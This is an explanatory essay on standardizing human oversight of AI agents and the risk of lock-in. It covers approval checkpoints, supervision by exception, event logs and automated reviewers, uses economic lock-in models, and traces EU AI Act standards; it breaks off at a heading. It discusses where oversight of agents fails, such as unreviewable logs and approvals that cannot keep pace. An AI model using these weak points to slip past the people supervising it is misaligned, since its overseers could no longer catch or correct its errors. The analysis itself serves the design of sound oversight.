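# Standardized oversight of AI agents and the risk of lock-in

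## What an oversight architecture is, and what it means to standardize one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a web browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions with text, an agent can also move files, change databases and send messages. Because these actions have effects outside the conversation, companies and governments want people to be able to supervise them, and regulators, standards bodies and software makers have begun to write down how. Their rules and products determine when a person must be able to step in, which events a system has to record, and how a system is divided into parts that someone can check. Arrangements set early may stop working as agents take on longer and more complex tasks, and by then they may be difficult to change.

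### Agents, tool calls and an example

Researchers and lawyers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The study then counts individual tool calls, each of which is one action an agent takes through a tool, such as running a command or sending a file.

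The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not define "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) define an agent by five traits: it breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without a person's approval for each one, changes things in its environment, and adjusts its plan according to the results. The unapproved steps make oversight a design problem, because somebody has to decide how many to allow and what a person gets to see of them.

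Accounting supplies a good example, since Nannini and colleagues already count invoice processing and account reconciliation among the common uses of agents. Suppose that at the end of each month a company has an agent reconcile its supplier invoices and send a summary to an outside auditor. The agent works through twelve steps:

1. List the month's invoices in the accounts mailbox.
2. Pass the PDF files to a subagent (an agent that receives its task from another agent and not from a person), which returns the supplier, date and amount of each.
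3. Fetch the purchase orders.
4. Compare invoices with orders.
5. Fetch the delivery records.
6. Compare invoices with deliveries.
7. Download the bank statement.
8. Compare invoices with payments.
9. Search old emails for an explanation of any mismatch.
10. Enter corrections in the company's ledger.
11. Write the summary.
12. Email the summary to the auditor.

The first nine steps only read and compare. Step 10 changes the books, but an accountant can change them back. Step 12 emails financial data outside the company, which nobody can reliably undo.

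Suppose that in step 2 the subagent misreads an invoice for €1,840 as €18,400. The supplier bills by the hour, so the purchase order has no fixed price and step 4 turns up nothing odd. In step 8 the agent finds a payment of €1,840 against a bill that seems ten times larger, and the old emails don't explain the difference. In step 10 the agent records a debt of €16,560 that does not exist, and in step 12 the false debt goes to the auditor, even though every tool call ran without a technical error.

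### The three parts of an oversight architecture

An oversight architecture is the arrangement of human roles, records and system boundaries through which people supervise an agent. The word "architecture" is already sometimes used in this sense. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates a task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, which monitors that work and may intervene in it. Both layers include people and organisations as well as software. For the invoice agent, the architecture includes the approval button, which accountant has the job of pressing it, and how much time that accountant has.

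The most visible part of an oversight architecture is the person's role in it. The usual phrase, "human in the loop", covers very different jobs. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, monitor a stream of activity, intervene during execution, inspect the final product or investigate an incident. Each role involves different information, delay and workload. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's level of autonomy by the role left to its user, on a five-step scale from operator to observer.

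Whether the accountant can catch the false debt depends heavily on their position in the process. An accountant who approves the plan sees twelve sensible lines and cannot catch the wrong number, because it does not exist yet. Under per-action approval, the agent pauses before each action and a person accepts or refuses it. The accountant could then catch the error at step 10, but only by comparing the number with the original PDF. Under supervision by exception, the agent keeps running, and a person steps in when an alert or their own monitoring gives them a reason to. An alert for unusually large ledger corrections might fire here, but one for unknown email recipients would not, because the auditor is a known recipient. A company can also use an automated reviewer, a model that decides in place of a person whether a proposed action may run.

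Companies can mix these positions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review as human oversight, and recommends matching them to each action's risk and reversibility. Following that advice, the accountant might let steps 1 to 9 run without intervening, review the ledger corrections in a batch and approve the email individually. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's overseer is often its user, who has to police the agent while also wanting the task finished.

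A second part is the event log, an automatic, time-ordered record of what a system did. Current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. An investigator tracing the false debt could find the misreading in a minute if the log kept the PDF next to the subagent's answer. If it kept only the answer, the investigator would see €18,400 pass from step to step and have to look elsewhere for the error.

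A log that keeps everything can be long to review. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. That is a lot to read to check two city names, and the log for a month of invoices would be far longer.

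The third part, decomposition, means dividing a system into parts, such as pieces of software, and placing checks or duties at the boundaries. Passi and Singh divide an agent into a language model, which turns a goal into a plan, and an action layer, which carries out the plan through tools. They argue that a supervisor has to check both, because the action layer can carry out a bad instruction exactly as given. In the invoice system, a simple program between the subagent and the main agent could add up the line items on each invoice and reject a total that does not match. The company could also set a limit at the boundary between the agent and the email account by letting the agent draft messages but withholding permission to send them.

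The parts may also be companies, as when one firm trains the model, a second builds the invoice product on top of it, and a third uses the product in its accounts department. Nannini and colleagues explain that European law treats the model and the finished system separately, with different duties for the provider of each. This division lets each party check what it understands best, but an error can get through when each assumes that another has checked. The Singapore document makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that hands out work to the subagents, responsible for keeping oversight coherent.

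These parts depend on one another. A request for approval needs a boundary at which the agent can pause and a record to show the person. Changing the person's role from step-by-step approval to monitoring will probably require rebuilding the log and the permissions too, which is one reason replacing an oversight architecture may take more than changing a setting.

### Four ways to fix a design

Standardizing an oversight architecture means making one arrangement the expected one across many systems. This can happen through law, a formal standard, a purchasing or certification requirement, or a product default.

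Legislatures sometimes write a design into a statute. The AI Act does so for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Article 14 bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Some police and border uses are exempt. Article 12 requires these systems' logs to include at least the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified it. Neither rule applies to an ordinary invoice agent.

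A formal standard comes from a standards body, usually through a committee of companies, experts and public authorities. According to the International Trade Administration, a US agency, standards are voluntary, while governments impose technical regulations and compliance is mandatory. The US Office of Management and Budget's circular on federal use of standards, OMB (2016), expects the bodies behind "voluntary consensus standards" to be open and balanced, to hear objections and to offer an appeal. Consensus here means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. European committees are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Although such standards are voluntary, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that if a developer follows the European standards, once they exist, its system will be presumed to conform with the EU AI Act. A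 company may well prefer that to arguing for a design of its own.

Buyers and certifiers can make a design standard without any new law. Under the OMB circular, federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards in procurement, except where this would be unlawful or impractical. Certification is one way to show that a product meets specified requirements. Suppose a large hospital group will buy the invoice agent only if it is certified to require a person's approval for every outgoing email. If the vendor finds it cheaper to build one version for everybody, a bakery with four suppliers will get the hospital group's oversight design too.

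The least formal route to a standard is the product default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, its programming agent, used to ask for approval before it ran commands or modified files. Most people start with the settings they receive, and Anthropic acknowledged that its default pushed new users towards approving each action. A design that becomes common this way, through adoption and defaults without a formal decision, is a de facto standard.

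A design standard prescribes how something must be built, for example that a person must approve every email the agent sends. A performance standard prescribes only the result, for example that no more than one summary in a thousand may reach the auditor with a wrong figure. OMB tells federal agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, and notes that many standards contain both kinds of requirement.

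Most real rules fall somewhere between the two kinds. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003), as quoted by the Mercatus Center, treat them as the ends of a spectrum along which regulators choose how much discretion to leave. Article 14 contains rules at several points on that spectrum. Its opening paragraph specifies a result, that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, while its rule on two verifiers specifies a design. The requirement that the overseer can halt the system through a stop button "or a similar procedure" falls between them.

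In principle, a performance standard should stay useful longer than one that prescribes methods, since a company can change its methods and still comply. But someone must be able to measure the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes measuring how often overseers detect problems, how well and how fast they intervene, how heavy their mental load is, and whether the system recovers. Checking that an approval button exists is much easier than making these measurements, so a rule meant to require effective oversight could in practice require only the button.

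### Two claims, not one

The worry about early standards joins two claims that need separate evidence:

- **(a)** Common oversight designs fail for capable agents.
- **(b)** Standardizing those designs makes them hard to replace.

Oversight fails, in the sense of claim (a), when the person in the assigned position cannot notice or stop a serious error in time. Passi and Singh explain that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done. A design can also fail by taking too much of a person's time, because an agent that needs attention at every step saves little labour. Some sources support a version of the claim. According to the Singapore document, people cannot approve every action as chains of actions grow longer, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether people can effectively oversee agents and subagents that interact at superhuman speed and scale.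 Neither passage shows that every oversight design fails, and the Singapore document recommends several.

Claim (b) concerns institutions and costs. It predicts lock-in, in which a design persists despite a better alternative because switching would cost any single adopter more than that adopter would gain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* counts the AI Act's detailed specification of oversight processes among the law's problems. Anthropic likewise argues that it is too early to mandate specific interaction patterns, such as human approval of every action. Its advice deserves somewhat less weight because it sells agents and has an interest in light rules. Even if such rules are unwise today, lawmakers may still be able to repeal them.

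Claim (a) can be true while claim (b) is false. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded from its own tests that an automated reviewer caught more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on August 7 that the reviewer would replace per-action approval as the default, and the change took effect on August 14 for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic could move this quickly because it controlled the setting. Users who had pinned another mode kept it, and large business customers stayed on the old default at first so that their administrators could review the change. If a statute had required a person to approve each command, Anthropic could not have made the switch on its own authority.

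A method can also be hard to replace and worth keeping. The ledger in step 10 almost certainly uses double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction as both a debit and a credit. Merchants were using it more than five hundred years ago. Accounting software, professional training and auditing practice are all built around it, so replacing it would be very expensive. Hardly anyone minds, because it works and because it lets auditors understand the books of a company they have never seen before. An oversight design could become just as entrenched and be worth keeping for the same reasons.

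The worry about lock-in comes true only if the same oversight design both works badly and is hard to change. Per-action approval might fail badly but be only a default that a vendor can change in a week. If the only rule that proved hard to change were a logging duty that stayed useful through thirty years in a statute, nobody would be stuck with a safeguard that does not work.

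## How a technical choice becomes locked in

Since the 1980s economists have argued about whether a market can stay with a worse design when a better one is available. The argument began with typewriter keyboards, but much of it applies to oversight designs, which also depend on trained people, suppliers and habits. The same literature gives good reasons to doubt that harmful lock-in is common.

### The keyboard

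In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian David (1985) asked why computer keyboards still start with the letters QWERTY when nothing in a computer requires it.

In 1867 Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter whose typebars struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see. When a bar stuck, the machine kept printing the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

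QWERTY's early lead was tiny. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival typewriters without typebars didn't jam. Some of these rivals used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers taught on Remington's layout from the start. Three conditions then worked together. First, the keyboard had to match the layout the typist had memorized, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Second, there were economies of scale, since every QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and every such machine made QWERTY a better layout to learn. Third, the investment in training was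 nearly irreversible because typists could not easily relearn. By then manufacturers could change their keys at little cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

David believed this had left the world with the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a different layout in 1932. David reported US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Few employers would pay for that retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David wrote that the story on its own was "simply illustrative".

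### Two technologies and a threshold

The economist W. Brian Arthur had already built a general model of the process. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to use. Drivers choose at random at first, but once one side gets well ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road at the right moment, everyone else joins it. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, before the *Economic Journal* published a version in 1989.

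In the model, companies choose one at a time, in random order, between technologies A and B, and each company keeps what it picks. Some companies naturally prefer A and others prefer B, but both technologies have increasing returns, meaning each becomes more valuable as more companies adopt it.

Let A be per-action approval and B be supervision by exception. Take a company that would rather have B. Its own value for A is *a*, its own value for B is *b*, and each earlier adopter of a design adds *s* to the value of that design. If n_A companies have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the company gets:

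- from A: a + s × n_A
- from B: b + s × n_B

It chooses A when the first sum is larger, so when s × (n_A − n_B) is greater than b − a. Dividing both sides by s gives the lead at which a company that prefers B will choose A anyway:

**n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s**

As an invented example, let a = 6, b = 10 and s = 0.1, so the threshold is (10 − 6)/0.1 = 40. Suppose 70 companies use per-action approval and 29 use supervision by exception, a lead of 41. A new company gets 6 + 7 = 13 from approval and 10 + 2.9 = 12.9 from supervision by exception. It sensibly picks approval, although it would have preferred supervision by exception if nobody had chosen yet. Its choice raises the lead to 42 for the next company.

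Companies that preferred approval from the start also keep choosing it, so from this point every company chooses it. Arthur calls this threshold an absorbing barrier. Before the market reaches it, the lead rises and falls randomly, like a gambler's winnings from coin tosses.

A head start can greatly increase a design's chance of taking the whole market. Suppose half of all companies have the opposite tastes (10 for approval and 6 for supervision by exception), so that there is a matching barrier on the other side. From an even start, each design has a 50 percent chance of taking the whole market. Now suppose approval is no better than before but starts 30 companies ahead because the first agent products happened to ship with it. It is then 11 steps from winning and 71 steps from losing, and the standard formula for such a random walk gives it a 71/82 chance of winning, or about 87 percent.

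Small subsidies don't undo lock-in. With a lead of 60, a subsidy of 1 to each company that picks supervision by exception has no effect, because the payoff from approval is still higher by 1. A subsidy of 3 is enough to win every newcomer that prefers supervision by exception. Arthur warned that this puts policy on a "razor-edge", where a subsidy either does nothing or drives out the leading technology.

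In this heavily simplified model, companies choose only once, they don't think about what later companies will do, nobody owns either technology, and the benefits of adoption keep growing forever. Arthur points out that if these benefits level off, the two technologies can share the market.

Arthur also thought that the most common real case differed from the basic model. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and when the conditions change, users and equipment have already adapted to it. The examples are the programming language FORTRAN, the narrow gauge of British railways and the American colour television system. The worry about AI agents is closest to this case, because a request for approval is reasonable when an agent runs three commands but much less so when it runs three thousand.

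### Why nobody moves first

Companies can of course change their minds. If they would all be better off with another design, why don't they all switch?

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner worked out when companies will switch from an old standard to a new one and when they will get stuck. If all the companies want to switch and each knows that the others do, they don't get stuck. The last company will follow once all the others have moved. The one before it knows this and moves too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first company, which can safely start. But if companies are unsure what the others want, an industry may keep an old standard that all its members would happily leave. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia.

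Imagine two hospitals that use the same outside auditor and both rely on per-action approval. Each would gain 3 if both switched to supervision by exception. A hospital that switched alone would lose 5, since it would have to pay the full cost of training the auditor on the new system. If a hospital thinks the other will follow with probability p, its expected gain from switching first is 3p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 5/8. If each hospital puts p at 1/2, both will wait, even though both would be better off if they switched together.

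The hospitals can resolve this uncertainty by telling each other that they want to switch. Farrell and Saloner found that talking helps when companies agree but can make inertia worse when their preferences differ, because a company that hears of another's reluctance becomes less willing to start switching. A standards committee gives companies a place to have this conversation, so standardization can help an industry leave an old design as well as keep the industry on it.

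People can also switch to a new standard too quickly. When a new standard gradually replaces an old one, the first to switch suffer most from incompatibility, which slows the change. But those who stay may be left with a standard that few others use, and those who rush to the new one have little reason to consider that harm. Supervision by exception could therefore spread too fast, before anyone has checked that its alerts work.

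### Reactors and the US Navy

A government did much of the choosing in nuclear power, where the stakes are much higher than in typing. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) examines why most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. Other designs used gas or heavy water, and Cowan reports that experts considered some of them better than light water for generating electricity.

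The US Navy wanted reactors for submarines, chose light water reactors early, and paid for years of development. When electricity companies became interested in nuclear power, American manufacturers already knew how to build this kind of reactor. By the time other designs were ready, light water reactors had suppliers, customers and experienced manufacturers.

An analysis in NEI Magazine accepts Cowan's account and adds that, in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. There is better evidence of how light-water reactors got ahead than of what the world lost as a result. The other designs never got the same funding and experience, so nobody can say how good they would have become.

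Cowan's history shows how one large customer with unusual needs can set the direction for everybody else. A submarine needs a compact reactor, which a power station on land does not. Similarly, an approval screen that suits programmers, who can usually undo a bad edit, might spread to accounts departments and hospitals simply because programmers had it first.

### The case against lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have spent much of their careers disputing all this. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they reviewed the records of typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. In a 1956 test for the US General Services Administration, for example, typists who retrained on Dvorak did no better than QWERTY typists who got the same amount of extra practice.

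The claim that retraining pays for itself in ten days is also odd, because hardly any typists retrained on their own. David can explain why an employer wouldn't pay for retraining, but a typist who could get much faster in two weeks had a strong reason to do it alone. The simplest explanation is that the gain was smaller than Dvorak's supporters believed. QWERTY is good evidence that a small early lead can decide which design wins, but it does little to show that the winning design was bad.

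Laboratory evidence should also lower confidence that lock-in happens easily. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experiments in 2009 to see whether people in a market would stay with an inferior product, and found no case of it, according to *Battle of the Keys* (2021) on the history blog Jane Takes On History. These results matter less for systems built around years of training and paperwork, which are difficult to recreate in a laboratory.

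Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, also separate three situations that people often lump together. "Path dependence" means that today's options depend on earlier choices, and the three degrees differ in whether anything went wrong:

| Degree | What happened | Example with oversight designs (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, and it does no harm | Everyone puts the approval button on the right of the screen |
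| Second | The choice was sensible at the time but later turns out worse than an alternative | Companies adopt per-action approval for short tasks, and nobody could have known how long tasks would become |
| Third | People knew of a better and feasible option, whose benefits exceeded its costs, and still did not get it | Companies know that another design works better and is worth the cost of moving, but each waits for the others |

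Only third-degree path dependence is a remediable error. People regret a second-degree outcome, but they could not have chosen better given what they knew at the time. If switching now would cost more than it gains, keeping the existing choice is the right decision. By this test, much of what people call lock-in is just the ordinary persistence of things that were expensive to build.

The distinction matters for anyone writing an oversight rule today. A legislator who required approval of every action in 2015 could have said the problem was unknown. The *Singapore Consensus* has since warned about long chains of actions, so a legislator who imposes the same requirement now has been told of the problem. If the rule fails for the reason in the warning, and a workable alternative existed, the mistake starts to look like third-degree path dependence.

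Liebowitz and Margolis argue that markets usually find a way around third-degree errors. In an example of Arthur's, the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B becomes the better technology after about thirty adoptions. Arthur argues that everyone chooses A, so the market never reaches the point where B is better. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the outcome depends on who knows these payoffs. If everyone does, and early adopters will share in the later benefits, they can choose B from the start. If only one person does, that person can buy the rights to B, pay the first thirty companies to use it, and earn the money back from the rest.

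In Arthur's model this can't happen because nobody owns the technologies, so the two sides disagree partly about whether technologies normally have owners. Whether an oversight design has an owner depends on its form. Anthropic owns Claude Code and could change its default by itself, but nobody owns a statute or the general idea of per-action approval.

The history of video recorders gives their argument some support. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 the electronics company RCA brought out a recorder in the rival VHS format that could record for four hours, compared with two for the latest Betamax. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, because buyers wanted to record whole films and football games. Sony's head start did not keep it in the lead once VHS was clearly better at something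 buyers cared about.

### Do oversight designs have increasing returns?

In Arthur's formula, the threshold depends heavily on *s*, the benefit that one company gets from another company's earlier choice. If *s* is near zero, the threshold is so high that no company will pick a design just because it is popular.

Users of an oversight design gain almost nothing directly when others adopt the same design. The economic history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains when connecting lines use its gauge. But an accountant in Leeds who approves each ledger correction gains nothing when an accountant in Lyon presses a similar button. Any increasing returns have to come indirectly, through the people and institutions around the software.

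Tooling may help lock in per-action approval. As more companies use approval requests, vendors will plausibly put more effort into making the screens clear and connecting them to other software. But one product can support several designs at once, as Claude Code did after its default changed, and in that case the tooling did not keep per-action approval in place. This evidence comes from only one vendor and one setting.

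Trained staff are the closest match to David's typists, but not a very good one, because touch typing takes a long time to learn and pressing "approve" takes no training. If training locks in either design, it will more likely be supervision by exception, where a person has to learn which alerts matter. A company's procedures are probably harder to change than its people's skills. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lasting physical equipment. A hospital that has written job descriptions, forms and night-shift rules around approvals will have to rewrite them all to switch, whatever its staff think of the new system.

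The argument is stronger for **auditors**. An auditor who has checked forty systems with per-action approval has a checklist, a price and some idea of what usually goes wrong, all of which help the next client. A company with an unusual oversight design has to pay somebody to work out how to check it. The advantage that earlier clients create for later ones is almost exactly what *s* represents, but it is inferred from how auditing works, not measured. Economists can measure such effects. Arthur cites studies that found strong evidence of increasing returns in American rail freight from 1870 onward. A comparable study of oversight would track how the cost of auditing each design changed as its number of clients grew.

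**Precedent** works in a similar way. Each time a regulator accepts one company's design, the next company to use it takes less risk, even if the two are competitors. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a 1991 model by Cowan in which each trial of a technology improves it and reduces the uncertainty about how good it is. A mediocre option that people understand can then keep beating a better one that hardly anyone has tried. Supervision by exception could be at this disadvantage, since a cautious company will want to see it work somewhere else first. This too is plausible, but nobody can show it until there are enough decisions about agents to count.

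Liability also pushes companies towards common practice, because courts often treat what an industry usually does as evidence of reasonable care. But following common practice doesn't always protect a company. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radio to pick up the weather forecast. Few tugs had radios, but the court decided that the whole industry might be behind in adopting them. So liability supports a common design only until a better one becomes well known, and after that it may help push companies to abandon the old one.

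All five routes are plausible in theory, but none is nearly as well supported by evidence as lock-in in railways. The best-supported observation is the change to Claude Code's default, which counts against strong lock-in. The more convincing routes, auditors and precedent, depend more on institutions than on software. This fits the wider evidence. In an encyclopedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior options had no empirical support in private markets, but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

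### When the gap between the designs grows

So far *a* and *b* have stayed fixed, but with AI agents they will probably change. As agents take on longer tasks, approving each action takes more of a person's time, so the gap *b* − *a* may grow. A larger gap raises the threshold, so a lead that was once big enough may become too small.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, s is 0.1 and the gap starts at 4. Suppose the gap grows by 2 a year as agents improve. Suppose also that approval starts with a lead of 55 companies, and that this lead grows by 10 a year for as long as newcomers prefer approval.

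| Year | Gap (b − a) | Lead that approval needs | Lead that approval has | A newcomer that values B more chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 | 55 | Per-action approval |
| 1 | 6 | 60 | 65 | Per-action approval |
| 2 | 8 | 80 | 75 | Supervision by exception |

In year 2, newcomers start choosing the alternative without any help from a regulator, because the gap of 8 exceeds approval's network advantage of 7.5. Existing users take longer to leave because they also face a switching cost. If that cost is 3, they stay in year 2, since the gap is smaller than the combined 10.5. But approval's lead shrinks as newcomers join the other side. If the lead falls to 65 in year 3 while the gap reaches 10, the network advantage of 6.5 plus the switching cost comes to only 9.5, and existing users start to leave too.

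Newcomers won't necessarily switch. In this example, the lead that approval needs to keep attracting them grows by 20 a year. If its actual lead also grew by 20 or more, newcomers would never switch, however bad approval became. For them to switch, the gap between the designs has to grow faster than the benefits of using the same design as others, and very fast adoption of agents under one design could prevent that. If those benefits level off, as Arthur thought they might, switching gets easier.

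The companies choosing a design also have to feel the gap between it and a better one. An accountant notices an afternoon spent clicking "approve", but missed errors are much harder to notice, and some of the harm falls on other people, such as an auditor who is shown a false debt or a patient whose record an agent has changed. If most of the harm from a bad design falls on outsiders, the gap can stay small for the company while it grows large for society. Competition won't fix that, which is one of the better arguments for having rules.

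The gap might also shrink if agents became more likely to take harmful actions that no alert could pick up, because a person's approval of important steps might then be worth more. Whether b − a grows depends on how well each design works in practice, which can't be determined from the economics.

### What a legal mandate changes

A mandate takes the decision away from the company. If a statute requires a person to approve every action, a company that wants to sell its product has to keep the approvals, whether the gap is 4 or 400. It can't choose supervision by exception, so the process in the table, where newcomers leave and then existing users follow, can't start.

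A legislature then has to make the change, but the gap doesn't affect legislators directly. They hear about it from companies that want cheaper oversight and may be exaggerating, and from auditors and vendors whose business depends on the current rule. The remedy Liebowitz and Margolis rely on, in which an owner pays early adopters to switch, doesn't work either, because early adopters would be breaking the law.

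Some rules are meant to stop companies from switching designs. A company may want to drop approvals because a new design is better, or because it is cheaper and the harm falls on someone else. A rule requiring approvals prevents the switch in both cases, so its value depends on which case is more common.

Law can also end a lock-in that a market can't. On Arthur's island, no driver can change sides alone. Sweden had the same problem on real roads, and in September 1967 a law moved all its traffic from the left side to the right in a single morning. A regulator who sets one date for everyone also solves the hospitals' problem, since neither hospital has to wonder whether the other will switch.

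Many rules fall between a free market and a mandate. They may allow a company to use another design but give the standard one some legal advantage, such as a presumption of conformity under European law. In Arthur's terms, this advantage adds a bonus, *p*, to the value of A, so the threshold becomes (b − a − p)/s. With the original numbers, a bonus of 3 cuts the required lead from 40 companies to 10. With a bonus above 4, a company that would otherwise prefer supervision by exception picks per-action approval even if no other company has. It can still switch later, but the gap in value between the two designs must first grow enough to cover the bonus.

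## How an oversight standard gains force, and how fast agents change meanwhile

A European standard gains the legal benefit described above only at the end of a long procedure. The standard on logging for AI systems is partway through, and the one on human oversight is slightly behind it. The drafters missed two deadlines, and legislators postponed the duties that the standards are meant to explain. Meanwhile, the agents that will have to follow the standards are changing quickly.

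### From an article of law to a draft

Since 1985, European product laws have tended to set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman. In the AI Act, for example, Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee it effectively. An engineer still has to work out which events to record and what the overseer needs to see.

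An ordinary invoice agent is not high-risk under the Act, but Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that screens CVs and ranks job applicants is. If the invoice agent's vendor also starts selling a hiring agent of this kind, it will have to satisfy both articles from 2 December 2027.

In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, to write the standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives April 2025 as the original deadline. CEN and CENELEC missed it. In June 2025 the Commission issued a new version of the request, M/613, with a deadline of August 2025, which they also missed.

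JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Seven Commission officials observe its work, but they can't vote and don't write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials read all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, had warned in 2024 that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time because so many parties have to agree.

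*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how the European committee's logging draft builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Under a 1991 agreement, the international body ISO can lead the technical work while CEN connects the result to European law. This saves effort, but the European committee does not fully control the schedule or content of the international standard.

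In January 2026 a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By May it covered only logging, and by August human oversight had its own draft, prEN 18229-3.

### Comments, votes and citation

The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date of 12 February 2025 still shown in its catalogue entry. During an enquiry, national standards bodies publish the draft, collect comments and vote. The German body, DIN, published the human oversight draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

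Normally the committee then works through the comments and the national bodies hold a second, formal vote. To speed things up, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the formal vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. The committee will deal with the comments in the next version, which it will start preparing as soon as the first one is out. Nannini and colleagues report that the measure covers six of the most delayed drafts.

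The shortcut can let known flaws into a published standard. For example, an engineer might point out that a requirement in a draft makes sense for ten tool calls but not for ten thousand. If enough national bodies vote yes anyway, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard without fixing the problem.

A harmonised standard is one that a European body wrote at the Commission's request. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission has assessed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that many people wrongly believe publication alone gives a standard legal effect.

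The Commission plans to use a checklist for that assessment. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This last criterion is hard to apply to human oversight, because oversight depends heavily on the overseer's time and training. A product standard can require a stop button or a warning message more easily than a limit of five agents per overseer. The Act separately requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign competent overseers, but the checklist probably pushes the standard towards software features.

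By late October 2026, only one AI Act standard had completed every step from drafting to citation by the Commission. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission's decision citing it appeared on 14 October.

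| Stage | Quality management (EN 18286) | Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public enquiry | Ended January 2026 | Opened 28 May 2026 | In Germany, 7 August to 7 October 2026 |
| Adoption or publication | 12 July 2026 | Planned for 30 May 2027 | Still a draft |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |

The quality management standard took 94 days to go from adoption to citation. If the logging standard appears on schedule and takes as long, the Commission will cite it around 1 September 2027, three months before the recruitment vendor's duties begin. That margin is thin, given that the draft entered its enquiry fifteen months late.

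Outsiders cannot easily find out who is making these decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The Commission replied that it had no record of which organisations the experts work for. It cited a March 2025 committee questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for lock-in because committee members who sell an old design have a reason to keep it, and outsiders cannot tell how many such members there are without knowing the experts' affiliations.

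### Voluntary, at a price

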